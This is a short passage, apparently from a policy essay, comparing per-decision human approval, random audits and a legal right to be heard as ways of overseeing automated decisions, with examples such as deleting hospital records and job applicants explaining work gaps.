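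These designs suit different kinds of decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor and handle exceptions, and people who set goals and review overall results. Individual approval makes sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a hospital's records, because reviewing so few costs little and the reviewer is less likely to approve out of habit. For millions of routine decisions, random audits with penalties would probably catch more errors per dollar than having a person approve each one.

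However, audits cannot replace a right to be heard. A low average error rate does not help an applicant who wants to explain a gap in their work history. The applicant needs a person who will read the explanation and has the authority to change the result. A legislature can protect this right at little expense by setting a deadline for the answer, much as California did with its 30-second hotline.
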